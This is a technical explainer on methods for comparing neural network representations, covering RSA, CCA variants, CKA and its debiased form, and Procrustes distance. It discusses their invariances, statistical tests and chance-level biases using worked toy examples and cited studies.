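Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, choose how to compare two lists of distances based on what a model predicts. They use rank correlation if the model predicts only the order of the distances, and Pearson correlation if it also predicts how large the gaps between them are. If the model predicts the ratios of the distances, so zero is meaningful, they use the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is the same as Pearson correlation without subtracting the means.

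The diagonal must be left out whichever correlation is used, because its zeros are the same in every RDM and including them makes any two tables look more alike. Using all 16 entries of each table raises the Pearson correlation between A and C from −0.5 to 0.11. *Avoiding illusory effects in representational similarity analysis* uses a simulation to show that including the diagonal can produce convincing correlations between completely unrelated data sets.

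### Euclidean, cosine or correlation distance

Euclidean distance depends on both the pattern and the strength of a layer's activity. Tripling every activation triples every distance but doesn't change the correlation between RDMs. Adding the same amount to a neuron's response to every input doesn't change the distances.

Cosine distance ignores the strength of the response to each input and compares only the directions of the two rows:

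d(xᵢ, xⱼ) = 1 − xᵢ·xⱼ / (‖xᵢ‖ ‖xⱼ‖)

Two inputs with activations (1, 1) and (3, 3) have a Euclidean distance of 2.83 but a cosine distance of 0, because cosine distance ignores the overall strength of the activations. Ignoring strength is useful if it reflects something irrelevant, such as the contrast of a photograph, but it discards information if the network uses strength to represent something.

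Cosine distance also depends on where zero lies. In layer A, cat and dog are as close as car and lorry, and these are the two closest pairs by both Euclidean and cosine distance. If we add 20 to the first neuron's response to every photograph, the Euclidean distances stay the same, but car and lorry become the farthest pair by cosine distance. Animals now have activations of about (30, ±1) and vehicles about (10, ±1), so the same small difference in the second neuron makes a wider angle for the vehicles. This can happen in real networks because many layers produce only zero or positive activations, which puts all the inputs to one side of the origin. Subtracting each neuron's mean first prevents the problem.

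Correlation distance is 1 minus the Pearson correlation between two rows, taken across neurons. It is 0 for perfectly correlated responses, 1 for uncorrelated ones and 2 for exactly opposite ones. As *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) notes, subtracting each row's mean and then taking the cosine distance gives the same result. Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe correlation distance as popular in brain research, where it removes a region's overall activity level so that the analysis complements studies of that level.

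In an artificial network, the mean across neurons may have no such meaning, and subtracting it can remove something important. Suppose layer A is rotated by 45 degrees, so that its neurons become (10a − b)/√2 and (10a + b)/√2. Subtracting their mean, 10a/√2, removes pattern a, the layer's strongest, and leaves only b. Correlation distance would then group the cat with the car and the dog with the lorry, although rotation doesn't change any Euclidean or cosine distance. The effect is extreme here because the layer has only two neurons.

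The choice of distance and correlation varies between studies. *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023) normalises the activations, then uses Euclidean distance within each model and Spearman correlation between models. If normalising means scaling each row to length 1, cosine distance would give the same result, because the squared Euclidean distance between two such rows is twice their cosine distance, so the ranks are identical. An RSA score should be reported with the distance and correlation used, along with any centring or scaling.

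### Writing down an RDM instead of measuring one

One of the two RDMs can come from a hypothesis instead of a layer. Suppose the hypothesis is that a layer of a language model groups words by part of speech. The corresponding RDM needs no activations:

Hᵢⱼ = 0 if words i and j belong to the same class, and 1 if they do not

Correlating H with the layer's RDM measures how well this grouping accounts for the layer's distances. The same method works with numerical properties, such as the difference in length between two sentences, and with people's judgements of how similar two things are.

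The hypothesis that a layer separates animals from vehicles gives an RDM for the photographs with a 0 for cat and dog, a 0 for car and lorry, and a 1 everywhere else. Its Pearson correlation is 1.00 with both layer A and layer B, but the hypothesis describes neither layer completely because it leaves out their weak neurons. With layer C, the Pearson correlation is −0.50 and the Spearman correlation is 0.

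Category RDMs contain many ties, and Spearman correlation can score such RDMs too highly. Nili and colleagues simulated brain data from a known set of distances and then tested several candidate RDMs, including the true one. Under Spearman correlation, two simple category RDMs scored significantly higher than the true RDM. Nili and colleagues therefore recommend a different rank correlation, Kendall's τ_A, whenever some of the candidates predict ties. It counts the pairs of distances that the two RDMs put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. A tied pair adds nothing to either count but is still included in the total, so an RDM with many ties cannot score highly. With layer A, the animal-and-vehicle RDM gets 0.87 from Spearman correlation but only 0.53 from τ_A. An exact copy of layer A's own RDM gets 1 from Spearman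 correlation and 0.8 from τ_A, because layer A has ties too.

A hypothesis can also take the form of a set of vectors, which gives finer distances than zeros and ones. In *Picking BERT's Brain*, Lepori and McCoy (2020) used this approach to study which context affects the representation of a verb in the language model BERT. They generated sentences such as "The doctors by the cars are ugly", where the subject is "doctors" but "cars" is closer to the verb. They took BERT's last-layer activations for "is" or "are" in each sentence and built three artificial representations to compare with them. Each joined a fixed, ready-made vector for the verb to a fixed vector for a noun, which was either the subject, the other noun in the sentence, or a random noun that wasn't in it.

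The subject version had a correlation of 0.524 with BERT, the other-noun version 0.478 and the random-noun version 0.440. In sentences with relative clauses, the correlations were 0.667, 0.651 and 0.600. Lepori and McCoy conclude that BERT's representation of the verb reflects both nouns, but reflects the subject more than the noun nearer to the verb.

Only the differences between these scores are very informative. In every version, half the numbers represent the verb and half represent one noun, and nobody expects BERT to use those proportions. The random-noun version scores nearly as well as the others, presumably because it contains the right verb. Most of the 0.524 score has nothing to do with subjects, but on its own it could easily have looked like strong evidence that BERT represents them.

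### Is the correlation more than chance?

The entries of an RDM are not independent, so the usual significance test for a correlation doesn't apply. Each input appears in n − 1 pairs, so changing the response to one input changes all of those distances. An RDM for 1,000 inputs has 499,500 entries, but they all come from 1,000 responses. Treating them as 499,500 independent observations would make almost any correlation appear significant.

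Diedrichsen and colleagues calculate the size of this dependence for noisy measurements of squared Euclidean distance. When the true responses are all the same and the noise is equal and independent, two distances that share an input have a correlation of 0.25, and two that share none are uncorrelated. The differences x₁ − x₂ and x₁ − x₃ correlate at 0.5 because both contain x₁, and for normally distributed values their squares correlate at 0.5², which is 0.25. A network's activations usually contain no measurement noise, but choosing inputs at random creates the same kind of dependence.

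The dependence can also make RSA worse at picking the better of two hypotheses. In earlier simulations that Diedrichsen and colleagues cite, ignoring it led to 3 to 12 percent fewer correct choices than the best available statistical test. They reweight the distances to remove the expected correlations between them. In its simplest form, the reweighted score is identical to linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), another measure of similarity between layers.

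A permutation test deals with the dependence by shuffling inputs instead of distances. It works as follows:

1. Calculate the correlation between the two RDMs.
2. Randomly reassign the input labels in one RDM, moving its rows and columns together.
3. Calculate the correlation again, and repeat the shuffle thousands of times.
4. Find the share of shuffles with a correlation at least as high as the original. This is the p-value.

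Shuffling breaks only the link between the two layers' inputs. Each shuffled RDM still describes a possible arrangement of the same points, so its entries depend on one another as before.

The test needs enough inputs. Four photographs can be ordered in only 24 ways. For layers A and B, eight of these orders give a Pearson correlation at least as high as the original, because some leave B's RDM unchanged and others turn it into an exact copy of A's. The p-value is therefore 0.33, despite a correlation of 1.00. Nili and colleagues put the minimum at seven inputs, since six allow only 720 orders, but their software requires 20.

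A low p-value here is weak evidence for any particular hypothesis, because it only counts against the idea that the RDMs are unrelated, which is seldom plausible. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* points out that correlations between RDMs tend to be positive even for very different representations, because stimuli that are physically very similar tend to be close together in all of them. Two layers can produce a low p-value just because each responds similarly to near-identical photographs. Testing whether one hypothesis fits better than another is more informative.

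Bootstrapping can answer that question. Shuffling labels cannot, because it simulates two unrelated RDMs rather than two hypotheses that fit equally well. Bootstrapping draws n inputs at random from the original n, allowing repeats, then rebuilds the RDMs and recalculates both scores. Repeating this many times shows how much the difference between the scores would vary with the selection of inputs. If an input appears twice in a sample, its distance to its own copy is zero in every RDM, so these pairs have to be removed for the same reason as the diagonal. *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* follows this procedure to compare networks with face-responsive regions of the macaque brain, using pictures of 25 faces from five angles each and 1,000 bootstrap samples. Nili and colleagues warn that basic bootstrap tests are slightly optimistic.

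Lepori and McCoy used a simpler method. They drew 100 samples of 200 sentences each, calculated the scores in every sample, and tested whether the difference between two hypotheses consistently had the same sign. All their differences were significant at p < 0.001. But their corpora had fewer than 1,900 sentences each, so an average sentence appeared in about 11 of the 100 samples. The test treats these overlapping samples as independent, so the p-values are probably too small. The order of the hypotheses was the same in both types of sentence, which is better evidence.

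### What RSA cannot show

RSA produces a similarity score, but it doesn't calculate weighted combinations of neurons, so it cannot identify which neurons or directions produce the agreement. SVCCA finds pairs of matching patterns, which Raghu could plot to see what two image classifiers shared.

Representational similarity analysis shows which inputs the layers treat differently. Comparing the RDMs of A and C entry by entry shows that the cat is far from the lorry in A and close to it in C. With more inputs, researchers often use multidimensional scaling, which places the inputs on a flat map so that the distances between them match those in the RDM as closely as possible. The researchers then have to work out what neighbouring inputs have in common.

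RSA can also miss a shared pattern that is weak in one of the layers. Layers A and C both contain pattern a, the split between animals and vehicles, and plain CCA finds it with a correlation of 1. But the distances in C depend mostly on pattern c, and pattern a adds only 2 to each of the two shortest distances and about 0.1 to each of the two longest. The RSA score is therefore −0.5, which gives no sign that the layers share a pattern.

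## Which differences between two layers should a measure ignore?

Plain CCA gives layers B and C from the earlier example a score of 1, while RSA with Pearson correlation gives them −0.49. Both results are correct. B and C contain the same two patterns at opposite strengths, and CCA ignores strength while RSA does not. A measure is invariant to a transformation if applying that transformation to a layer leaves the score unchanged, so anyone choosing a measure has to decide which differences to ignore.

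Klabunde and colleagues arrange the usual choices in a hierarchy. The narrowest is reordering the neurons. Orthogonal transformations (rotations and reflections) include every reordering. Invertible linear transformations include every orthogonal transformation, but may also stretch the cloud of inputs more in one direction than another. Separately, a measure may ignore the layer's overall scale. The table also includes centered kernel alignment (CKA) and the orthogonal Procrustes distance, which this section explains below.

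| Measure | Ignores rotation? | Ignores overall scale? | Ignores any invertible linear transformation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | yes | yes | yes |
| SVCCA | yes | yes | only if the cut keeps the same subspace |
| PWCCA | no | yes | no |
| RSA (Euclidean distance, Pearson correlation) | yes | yes | no |
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | no |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | yes | only after normalising | no |

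Raghu and colleagues wanted the widest invariance. Kornblith and colleagues argued for ignoring only rotations, reflections and overall scale.

### Can the next layer undo the difference?

Raghu and colleagues valued CCA's invariance because it lets researchers compare layers with no natural alignment, such as those of different architectures. Klabunde and colleagues also credit them with arguing that the next layer could undo any invertible linear transformation without changing the network's output.

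This is true only if the next layer's weights change along with the activations. The argument also depends on a network being able to produce the transformed activations. Many layers end in a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Most rotations of such a layer's activations would create negative numbers, which a ReLU cannot output.

*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) works out which linear transformations have the same effect before a ReLU as after it. The only ones are reordering the neurons, multiplying each neuron by its own positive number, and combinations of the two. CCA ignores all invertible linear transformations, a much larger set, so it ignores more than the argument from the next layer justifies.

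The result doesn't fully support Kornblith and colleagues either. A measure that ignores all rotations ignores many that a ReLU layer could never undergo. Its score also changes when one neuron's activations double and the next layer's weights halve to compensate, although the network's output stays the same. A measure can't ignore both rotation and the rescaling of single neurons without ignoring every invertible linear transformation, because singular value decomposition breaks any such transformation into a rotation, a rescaling of single axes and another rotation. Klabunde and colleagues list versions of CKA and Procrustes that ignore only transformations that a ReLU layer could undergo.

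### Does training depend on scale?

Kornblith and colleagues object that training itself depends on how strong each pattern is. The simplest case is a linear readout that gradient descent trains on a layer's activations, repeatedly moving the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, give the readout's weight along principal direction i after training for time t, with squared error and very small steps:

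wᵢ(t) = e^(−λᵢt) wᵢ(0) + (1 − e^(−λᵢt)) ŵᵢ

Here ŵᵢ is the best weight and λᵢ is proportional to the variance along that direction. In layer B, pattern a has a variance of 100 and pattern c a variance of 1. By the time the readout has moved 95 percent of the way to its best weight for a, it has moved only 3 percent of the way for c. A readout would therefore learn a first from layer B and c first from layer C, although CCA scores the two layers as identical.

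If training runs to the end and there are more inputs than directions, the readout reaches the same predictions from either layer, so the difference matters only when training stops early or inputs are scarce. Wadia and colleagues prove a more general result for networks whose first layer connects every input feature to every neuron and whose starting weights favour no direction. Under gradient descent, these networks' predictions on new inputs depend on the training labels and the dot products between inputs, but on nothing else about the inputs.

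Whitening, which is part of CCA, removes information from this table. If there are at least as many features as training and test inputs combined, whitening all the inputs together turns the table into the identity matrix, and the network cannot generalise at all. Wadia and colleagues expect little harm when there are far more inputs than features. In experiments, they also found that whitening worsened generalisation in convolutional networks, which their proof does not cover. The premise that scale matters to training is therefore well supported, particularly for wide layers and small datasets.

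The assumption that rotation does not matter is less secure. Kornblith and colleagues point out that if the starting weights come from a rotationally symmetric distribution, rotating a layer's activations gives the same distribution of training runs. This is true of gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam, which scales each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. Because Adam scales each weight separately, the result of training depends on the choice of axes.

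In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024), Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues tested this by running Adam in randomly rotated coordinates. Rotating all the weights together slowed the training of a small GPT-2 language model by 16 percent and of an image transformer by 96 percent, but had little effect on a ResNet, a convolutional network. Rotating only the weights that lead into the same neuron did no significant harm in any of the three models. This last test is the closest to rotating the activations a layer receives, so the slowdowns are weak evidence against ignoring rotation in similarity scores.

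*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) gives a more direct counterexample. In a transformer, the scores that determine how much one token attends to another depend on two weight matrices only through their product. Rotating both matrices together leaves the product, and so the network's function, unchanged. Singh trained pairs of transformers that differed only by such a rotation. Gradient descent kept them together, but Adam separated them at the first step, and by the end of training their products had a relative difference of 56 percent. For networks trained with Adam, the reason to ignore rotation therefore has to be that it preserves every distance and angle between inputs.

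Kornblith and colleagues also argue that strength is consistent across seeds, since the largest principal components recur. They checked this by comparing how two networks' tables of dot products acted on the same directions. The tables agreed for directions with large variance, but there were far fewer of these than neurons in the layer. In the last layer before the classifier, which has 64 neurons, the networks shared about 10 directions, roughly the number of classes in CIFAR-10 (10).

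There is good evidence that the same patterns are strong in networks trained from different seeds, which would seldom happen if strength were arbitrary. But the match with the number of classes suggests that the task determines many of the strongest patterns in this layer, and a weak pattern can still affect the network's answer.

### What happens when a layer is wider than the dataset?

Kornblith and colleagues' Theorem 1 shows a practical cost of the wider invariance. Let X and Y be activation matrices with n rows and p columns, and let s be a measure whose score stays the same under any invertible linear transformation of the first layer. If X and Y both have rank n, then

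s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z)

for every layer Z. Rank n means that no input's row is a weighted sum of the other rows, which is possible only if the layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs.

The proof constructs a transformation A that turns X into Y. If p equals n, both matrices are square and invertible, so A = X⁻¹Y gives XA = Y. If p is larger, adding p − n independent rows to each matrix makes both square, and the same construction works. Multiplying X by A doesn't change the measure, so s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

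Subtracting the column means, as CCA does, lowers the highest possible rank by one. With four photographs, a layer of three neurons that respond with patterns a, b and c can therefore produce every possible centred pattern by combining those three. CCA gives this layer a score of 1 with any other layer, including one filled with random numbers. SVCCA's cut depends on scale, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but a similar problem arises if it keeps nearly as many directions as there are inputs.

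Some convolutional layers have more neurons than the training set has examples. Kornblith and colleagues find it unnatural that comparing two networks could take more data than training them. Measures that ignore only rotation avoid the problem because the distances between inputs can still differ from one wide layer to another. The theorem is a weaker objection when inputs are plentiful. With language models, for example, a few thousand sentences supply tens of thousands of tokens.

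Widening the invariance further makes a measure less useful. Mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, ignores every invertible transformation, including nonlinear ones. In a network whose layers are all invertible, mutual information is the same for every pair of layers, so it cannot distinguish between them.

### Centered kernel alignment

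Kornblith and colleagues propose CKA as a measure that keeps information about strength. It starts, like RSA, with a table that compares every pair of inputs. After centring the columns of X, the matrix XXᵀ contains the dot product between each pair of rows. Multiplying the matching entries of two layers' tables and adding them up gives

Σᵢⱼ (XXᵀ)ᵢⱼ (YYᵀ)ᵢⱼ = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = tr(YᵀXXᵀY) = ‖YᵀX‖²

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Moving the last matrix in a product to the front doesn't change tr, so comparing similarities between inputs (the left side) gives the same number as comparing neurons (the right side). Each entry of YᵀX is the dot product of one neuron in Y with one in X.

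This number grows with the scale of the activations, so linear CKA divides it by the corresponding values for each layer with itself:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖ )

The CKA score runs from 0 to 1. For layers A and B, which share their strong pattern, YᵀX has a single nonzero entry of 400, and the score is 160,000/160,016, or 0.9999. For A and C, whose shared pattern is weak in C, the entry is 40 and the score is 0.01. For B and C, CKA is 0.02, while CCA is 1.

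Its relation to CCA is easiest to see through the principal components. Let uᵢ and u′ⱼ be the columns of U from the singular value decompositions of X and Y, and let λᵢ and λ′ⱼ be the squares of the matching singular values. If both layers have p neurons, then

mean squared canonical correlation = Σᵢⱼ ⟨uᵢ, u′ⱼ⟩² / p

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ λ′ⱼ ⟨uᵢ, u′ⱼ⟩² / √( Σᵢ λᵢ² · Σⱼ λ′ⱼ² )

Both formulas add up the squared overlaps between the two layers' components, but CKA weights each overlap by the variance of both components. If the components in one pair each have a tenth of the standard deviation of those in another, their overlap counts one ten-thousandth as much, so low-variance components barely affect CKA. Whitening both layers makes all the variances equal, and if the layers have equal width, CKA then equals the mean squared canonical correlation.

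CKA is also closely related to RSA. The squared distance between two inputs is xᵢ·xᵢ + xⱼ·xⱼ − 2xᵢ·xⱼ, so the table of dot products determines the RDM. If the columns are centred, the squared distances also determine the dot products. RSA usually correlates the distances and leaves out the diagonal, whereas CKA takes the cosine of the angle between the two full tables of dot products, including the diagonal. RSA therefore gives A and C a score of −0.5, while CKA, which cannot be negative, gives them 0.01.

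Kornblith and colleagues compared inputs using the dot product and also using a Gaussian function of distance, which can give more weight to close neighbours. The two methods gave similar results in most experiments.

### The orthogonal Procrustes distance

CCA gives every direction equal weight, and CKA gives nearly all the weight to the strongest. The orthogonal Procrustes distance falls between them. It rotates or reflects one layer to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the difference that remains:

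d(X, Y) = min over Q of ‖XQ − Y‖ = √( ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2(σ₁ + σ₂ + …) )

Here Q is any orthogonal matrix and σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values of YᵀX. Expanding the squared difference gives ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2tr(YᵀXQ). Rotation doesn't change ‖X‖, so the best Q maximizes the trace, and the maximum is the sum of the singular values. The right-hand formula also works for layers of different widths, as *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) notes.

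The numerator of CKA, ‖YᵀX‖², equals σ₁² + σ₂² + …, so CKA adds up the squares of the numbers that Procrustes adds up directly, which gives the largest of them more influence. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) illustrates this with two layers that have the same components at different strengths, given by their singular values. For these layers, the squared Procrustes distance is the sum of the squared differences between their singular values, while CKA depends mainly on the largest. The CCA distance is zero, provided that none of the singular values is zero.

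Researchers usually first centre the columns and divide each matrix by its norm, so that overall scale doesn't matter. The distance then ranges from 0 to √2 (about 1.41). It is 0.14 for layers A and B, 1.34 for A and C, and 1.27 for B and C.

Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, turn the choice between CCA and Procrustes into a dial. They multiply the centred matrix X by

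αI + (1 − α)(XᵀX)^(−1/2)

before finding the best rotation. Setting α to 1 leaves the layer as it is, which gives Procrustes. Setting α to 0 whitens it completely, which gives a form of CCA. Values in between reduce the differences in strength without removing them.

Williams and colleagues also show that Procrustes satisfies the triangle inequality, which means the distance from one layer to another is never more than the distance by way of a third. Some methods for grouping large collections of networks rely on this property, which the usual CCA, RSA and CKA scores lack. An angular version of Procrustes has it too, and ignores overall scale. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) relates the two versions. If d is the Procrustes distance between normalised layers, the cosine of the angle is 1 − d²/2, which gives 8 degrees for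 A and B and 84 degrees for A and C.

The Procrustes distance is also related to what a later layer could read out. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) proves that, with suitable normalisation, the distance gives upper and lower bounds on the average difference between what linear readouts can extract from two layers. The paper treats the question of which measure is "better" as unsettled.

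### Finding the matching layer

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a test of these measures. They trained ten convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with the same 10-layer architecture but different random seeds. For each layer of one network, they used the measure to find the most similar layer in each of the others, and counted the match as correct if both layers had the same position. They left out the output layer, so random guessing among the remaining nine would be correct 11 percent of the time.

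They repeated the test on the encoders of ten transformers that translate English into German. Each encoder has 12 sublayers, so guessing would be correct about 8 percent of the time. They took activations from four places within each sublayer, and the table shows the lowest and highest percentages of correct matches across those places.

| Measure | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
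| CCA | 1.4 | 85.3 to 94.9 |
| SVCCA | 9.9 | 75.9 to 89.5 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 87.0 to 96.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9 to 83.7 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6 to 95.6 |

On the convolutional networks, linear CKA was almost always right, while the three CCA-based measures did no better than guessing. On the transformers, every measure did much better than chance, and CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four places.

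CCA's 1.4 percent is far below chance, so something must have pulled its scores towards the wrong layers, and layer size is a likely cause. If each position in the image counts as a neuron, the first two layers have 16,384 neurons each and the last of the nine, a pooling layer, has 64. Over the 50,000 training images, a regression on 16,384 unrelated neurons would explain about a third of the variance of any pattern by chance, which favours wide layers whatever they contain. The transformer layers all have the same width, and Kornblith and colleagues compared them over 75,804 tokens. CCA's invariance was the same in both tests, so it cannot fully explain the failure on convolutional networks.

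The transformers provide one piece of evidence that strength carries information. One operation in each sublayer multiplies each neuron's activation by its own factor. After this step, CKA shows a checkerboard pattern in which attention sublayers resemble one another and feed-forward sublayers resemble one another. The pattern recurs across seeds. CCA gives exactly the same scores before and after the step, so it cannot detect any structure that the step adds.

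A measure could also match some layers correctly without comparing anything the networks had learned. The nine layers compared in the convolutional networks come in only five sizes, so matching layers by size and guessing among ties would be right 56 percent of the time. Linear CKA's 99.3 percent is well above that rate, but linear regression's 45.4 percent is below it.

A deeper objection is that the test assumes a different training seed changes a layer less than moving to another depth does. A measure fails whenever it scores some other layer in the second network as more similar to a given layer than that layer's counterpart. The assumption is reasonable for networks with the same design, the same data and similar accuracy, and it doesn't require matching layers to be nearly identical. But if networks trained from different seeds did arrange their computations differently, a measure that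 detected this would fail the test.

Ding and colleagues found signs that some sensitivity to the random seed is useful. They compared BERT language models fine-tuned from different seeds, whose accuracy varied widely on unusual sentences, and PWCCA and Procrustes tracked those differences in accuracy better than CKA did. PWCCA's sensitivity looks like a failure in another of their comparisons, where it measured a greater distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models trained from different seeds than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network.

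## How many inputs and which baselines does a comparison need?

Over 50,000 images, a layer of 16,384 neurons can reproduce about a third of any pattern by chance, which is probably one reason CCA matched layers poorly between convolutional networks. This effect depends on the number of inputs and the width of the layers. A raw score of 0.5 therefore can't be interpreted on its own, because it could come from two layers that share half their patterns or from two layers of random numbers.

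### The chance level of CCA

Take two unrelated layers with p₁ and p₂ neurons, where p₂ is the larger number, and n inputs. Let Q₁ and Q₂ again hold perpendicular patterns of length 1 that span the two layers. Kornblith and colleagues write the mean squared canonical correlation as

(ρ₁² + ρ₂² + …) / p₁ = ‖Q₂ᵀQ₁‖² / p₁

The chance level follows in three steps:

1. Each column of Q₁ is a response pattern with mean zero. Such patterns fill a space of n − 1 dimensions, because subtracting the mean removes one.
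2. If the layers are unrelated, the column points in a random direction relative to the second layer. Its squared length is 1, and on average each of the n − 1 perpendicular directions gets an equal share, 1/(n − 1).
3. The second layer covers p₂ of these directions, so it captures p₂/(n − 1) of the column's squared length. The same holds for every column, so the expected mean squared correlation is p₂/(n − 1).

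Two unrelated layers of 512 neurons therefore score about 0.5 on 1,025 inputs and 0.05 on 10,241. Randomly shuffling the inputs of one layer gives exactly this average for any two layers, not just layers of random numbers, as long as no neuron is a weighted sum of others in its layer and p₂ is at most n − 1.

SVCCA averages the correlations without squaring them, which gives a higher score than averaging their squares. *High-Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis* (Bykhovskaya and Gorin, 2023) describes a 1980 result by Wachter that most sample correlations between independent data sets are well above zero when the widths are comparable to the number of inputs. For two independent layers of 512 neurons, Wachter's distribution gives a mean of about 0.64 on 1,025 inputs and 0.19 on 10,241. The two digit-reading networks in the SVCCA tutorial, with 500 neurons and 10,000 images, had an unsquared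 mean of 0.41. Unrelated layers would score nearly half that.

SVCCA's chance level depends on the number of directions it keeps. With 20 directions from each layer and the same 10,000 images, the mean correlation of unrelated layers is about 0.04, compared with the tutorial's score of 0.73. For plain CCA, reducing the mean squared correlation of unrelated layers to 0.05 requires about 20 inputs per neuron of the wider layer, or roughly 82,000 inputs for 4,096 neurons.

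Too few inputs also distort the patterns that CCA finds. Bykhovskaya and Gorin prove that the estimated patterns stay at an angle to the true ones unless the number of inputs grows much faster than the layer widths. This error affects plots of the matched patterns and methods that weight them, such as PWCCA.

### Correlations that have to equal 1

On n inputs, two layers with p₁ and p₂ dimensions lie in a space of n − 1 dimensions, so they must share at least p₁ + p₂ − (n − 1) dimensions, just as two planes through the centre of a room must share a line. Each shared dimension gives a canonical correlation of exactly 1. For example, two layers of 512 neurons on 801 inputs have at least 224 perfect correlations, whatever they compute. If the wider layer alone fills the space, every correlation is 1, which is the situation in Kornblith and colleagues' Theorem 1.

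The small layers A, B and C have this problem. Four photographs leave only three dimensions, so two layers of two neurons each must share at least one dimension. The correlation of 1 between A and B was therefore unavoidable, and their mean correlation of 0.5 is the lowest score any two such layers can get.

### The bias in CKA

CKA has a chance level too. Averaging over all ways of reassigning one layer's inputs gives

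chance CKA = √(γ₁γ₂) / (n − 1), where γ = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

The λᵢ are a layer's squared singular values, as before. The participation ratio γ measures how many directions carry substantial variance. It is 1 if a single direction carries all the variance, and equals the number of neurons if every direction carries the same amount. In most real layers, a few directions carry most of the variance, so CKA's chance level is usually lower than CCA's. CKA's chance level for layers A and C is 0.34, because γ is 1.02 for each and n − 1 is only 3. Their CKA score of 0.01 is far below what shuffled photographs would give.

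Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, quote an approximation for the expected score between two layers of independent random numbers. If both layers have p neurons and are compared on n inputs, it reduces to p/(p + n + 1). This gives 0.33 for 512 neurons on 1,025 inputs and 0.99 for 100,000 neurons on 1,000 inputs. They also compared a random table of 1,024 inputs by 1,024 neurons with random tables that had the same number of inputs and between 10 and 250,000 neurons. By their formula, the expected score rises from 0.07 to 0.71 as the number of neurons grows, although the tables are unrelated.

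The bias also affects layers that are related. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, consider two layers that each mix a shared signal with independent noise. If the mixture is half and half, CKA is 0.25 with unlimited inputs. With a fixed number of inputs, it approaches 1 as the layers widen.

RSA avoids this bias. With the diagonal left out, its correlation averages exactly zero over all reassignments of the inputs, though any single reassignment may give a value above or below zero.

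### Debiased CKA

The diagonal also biases CKA. Each diagonal entry in a layer's table of dot products compares an input with itself, so it is never negative. Multiplying two layers' diagonals therefore adds to the score whether or not their representations are similar. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that this contribution shrinks only in proportion to 1/n.

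The usual correction replaces the sum in CKA with an unbiased estimate that Song and colleagues derived. Let K and L be the two tables of dot products with their diagonals set to zero. Let kᵢ and lᵢ be the sums of row i in each table, and k and l the sums of all entries. The estimate is

H(K, L) = [ Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ − 2 Σᵢ kᵢlᵢ / (n − 2) + kl / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) ] / ( n(n − 3) )

The first term compares only pairs of different inputs, and the other two centre the tables without using their diagonal entries. Debiased CKA is then H(K, L) / √( H(K, K) · H(L, L) ). It can be negative, and it is close to zero for unrelated layers. For layers A and C it is −0.5, the same as their RSA score. Chun and colleagues note that a ratio of unbiased estimates is still somewhat biased, but find the bias small in practice.

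Murphy and colleagues show how much the correction can matter. They compared two image classifiers with brain recordings from people who had viewed the same pictures. Ordinary CKA rose over the layers of both networks, which suggested that later layers matched the brain better. But it also rose after they shuffled which recording went with which picture. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher for the original fMRI data than for the shuffled data, and for magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields, the two were equal. Debiased CKA was zero for all the shuffled data. For the original data, it showed a small similarity for fMRI and none for magnetoencephalography.

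The same fault appears with language models. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), adding random noise to the representations or shuffling one of the tables raised ordinary CKA but not debiased CKA. The formula for the chance level explains the effect of noise, which spreads variance over more directions and so increases γ.

Debiased CKA can err in the other direction if a researcher sees only some of the neurons. Chun and colleagues calculate that it then comes out too low by a factor of about

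1 / √( (1 + (γ₁ − 1)/q₁)(1 + (γ₂ − 1)/q₂) )

where q₁ and q₂ are the numbers of neurons sampled, and γ₁ and γ₂ describe the full populations. Two populations with identical geometry and 300 equally strong directions should score 1, but with 200 neurons from each they score about 0.40. Chun and colleagues' own estimator corrects for both kinds of sampling. The problem mainly concerns brain recordings, because every neuron of an artificial network is available. It returns if someone saves memory by keeping a random subset of neurons.

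### Shuffling the inputs

Debiasing formulas exist for only a few measures, but the shuffling used in RSA's permutation test works for all of them. Gröger and colleagues shuffle 200 times in their synthetic tests and take τ, roughly the value that only 5 percent of the scores exceed. The calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or 0 if the raw score s is below τ. With τ at 0.34, a raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.24.

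Searching over layers also inflates scores. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances of a high score, and two 48-layer models give 2,304. Gröger and colleagues confirmed with random numbers that the best CKA score rises with the number of layers. Researchers can correct for this by applying the same shuffle to all the layers of a model, recording the best score, and repeating, so that the baseline includes the search. Correcting each pair separately doesn't account for the search.

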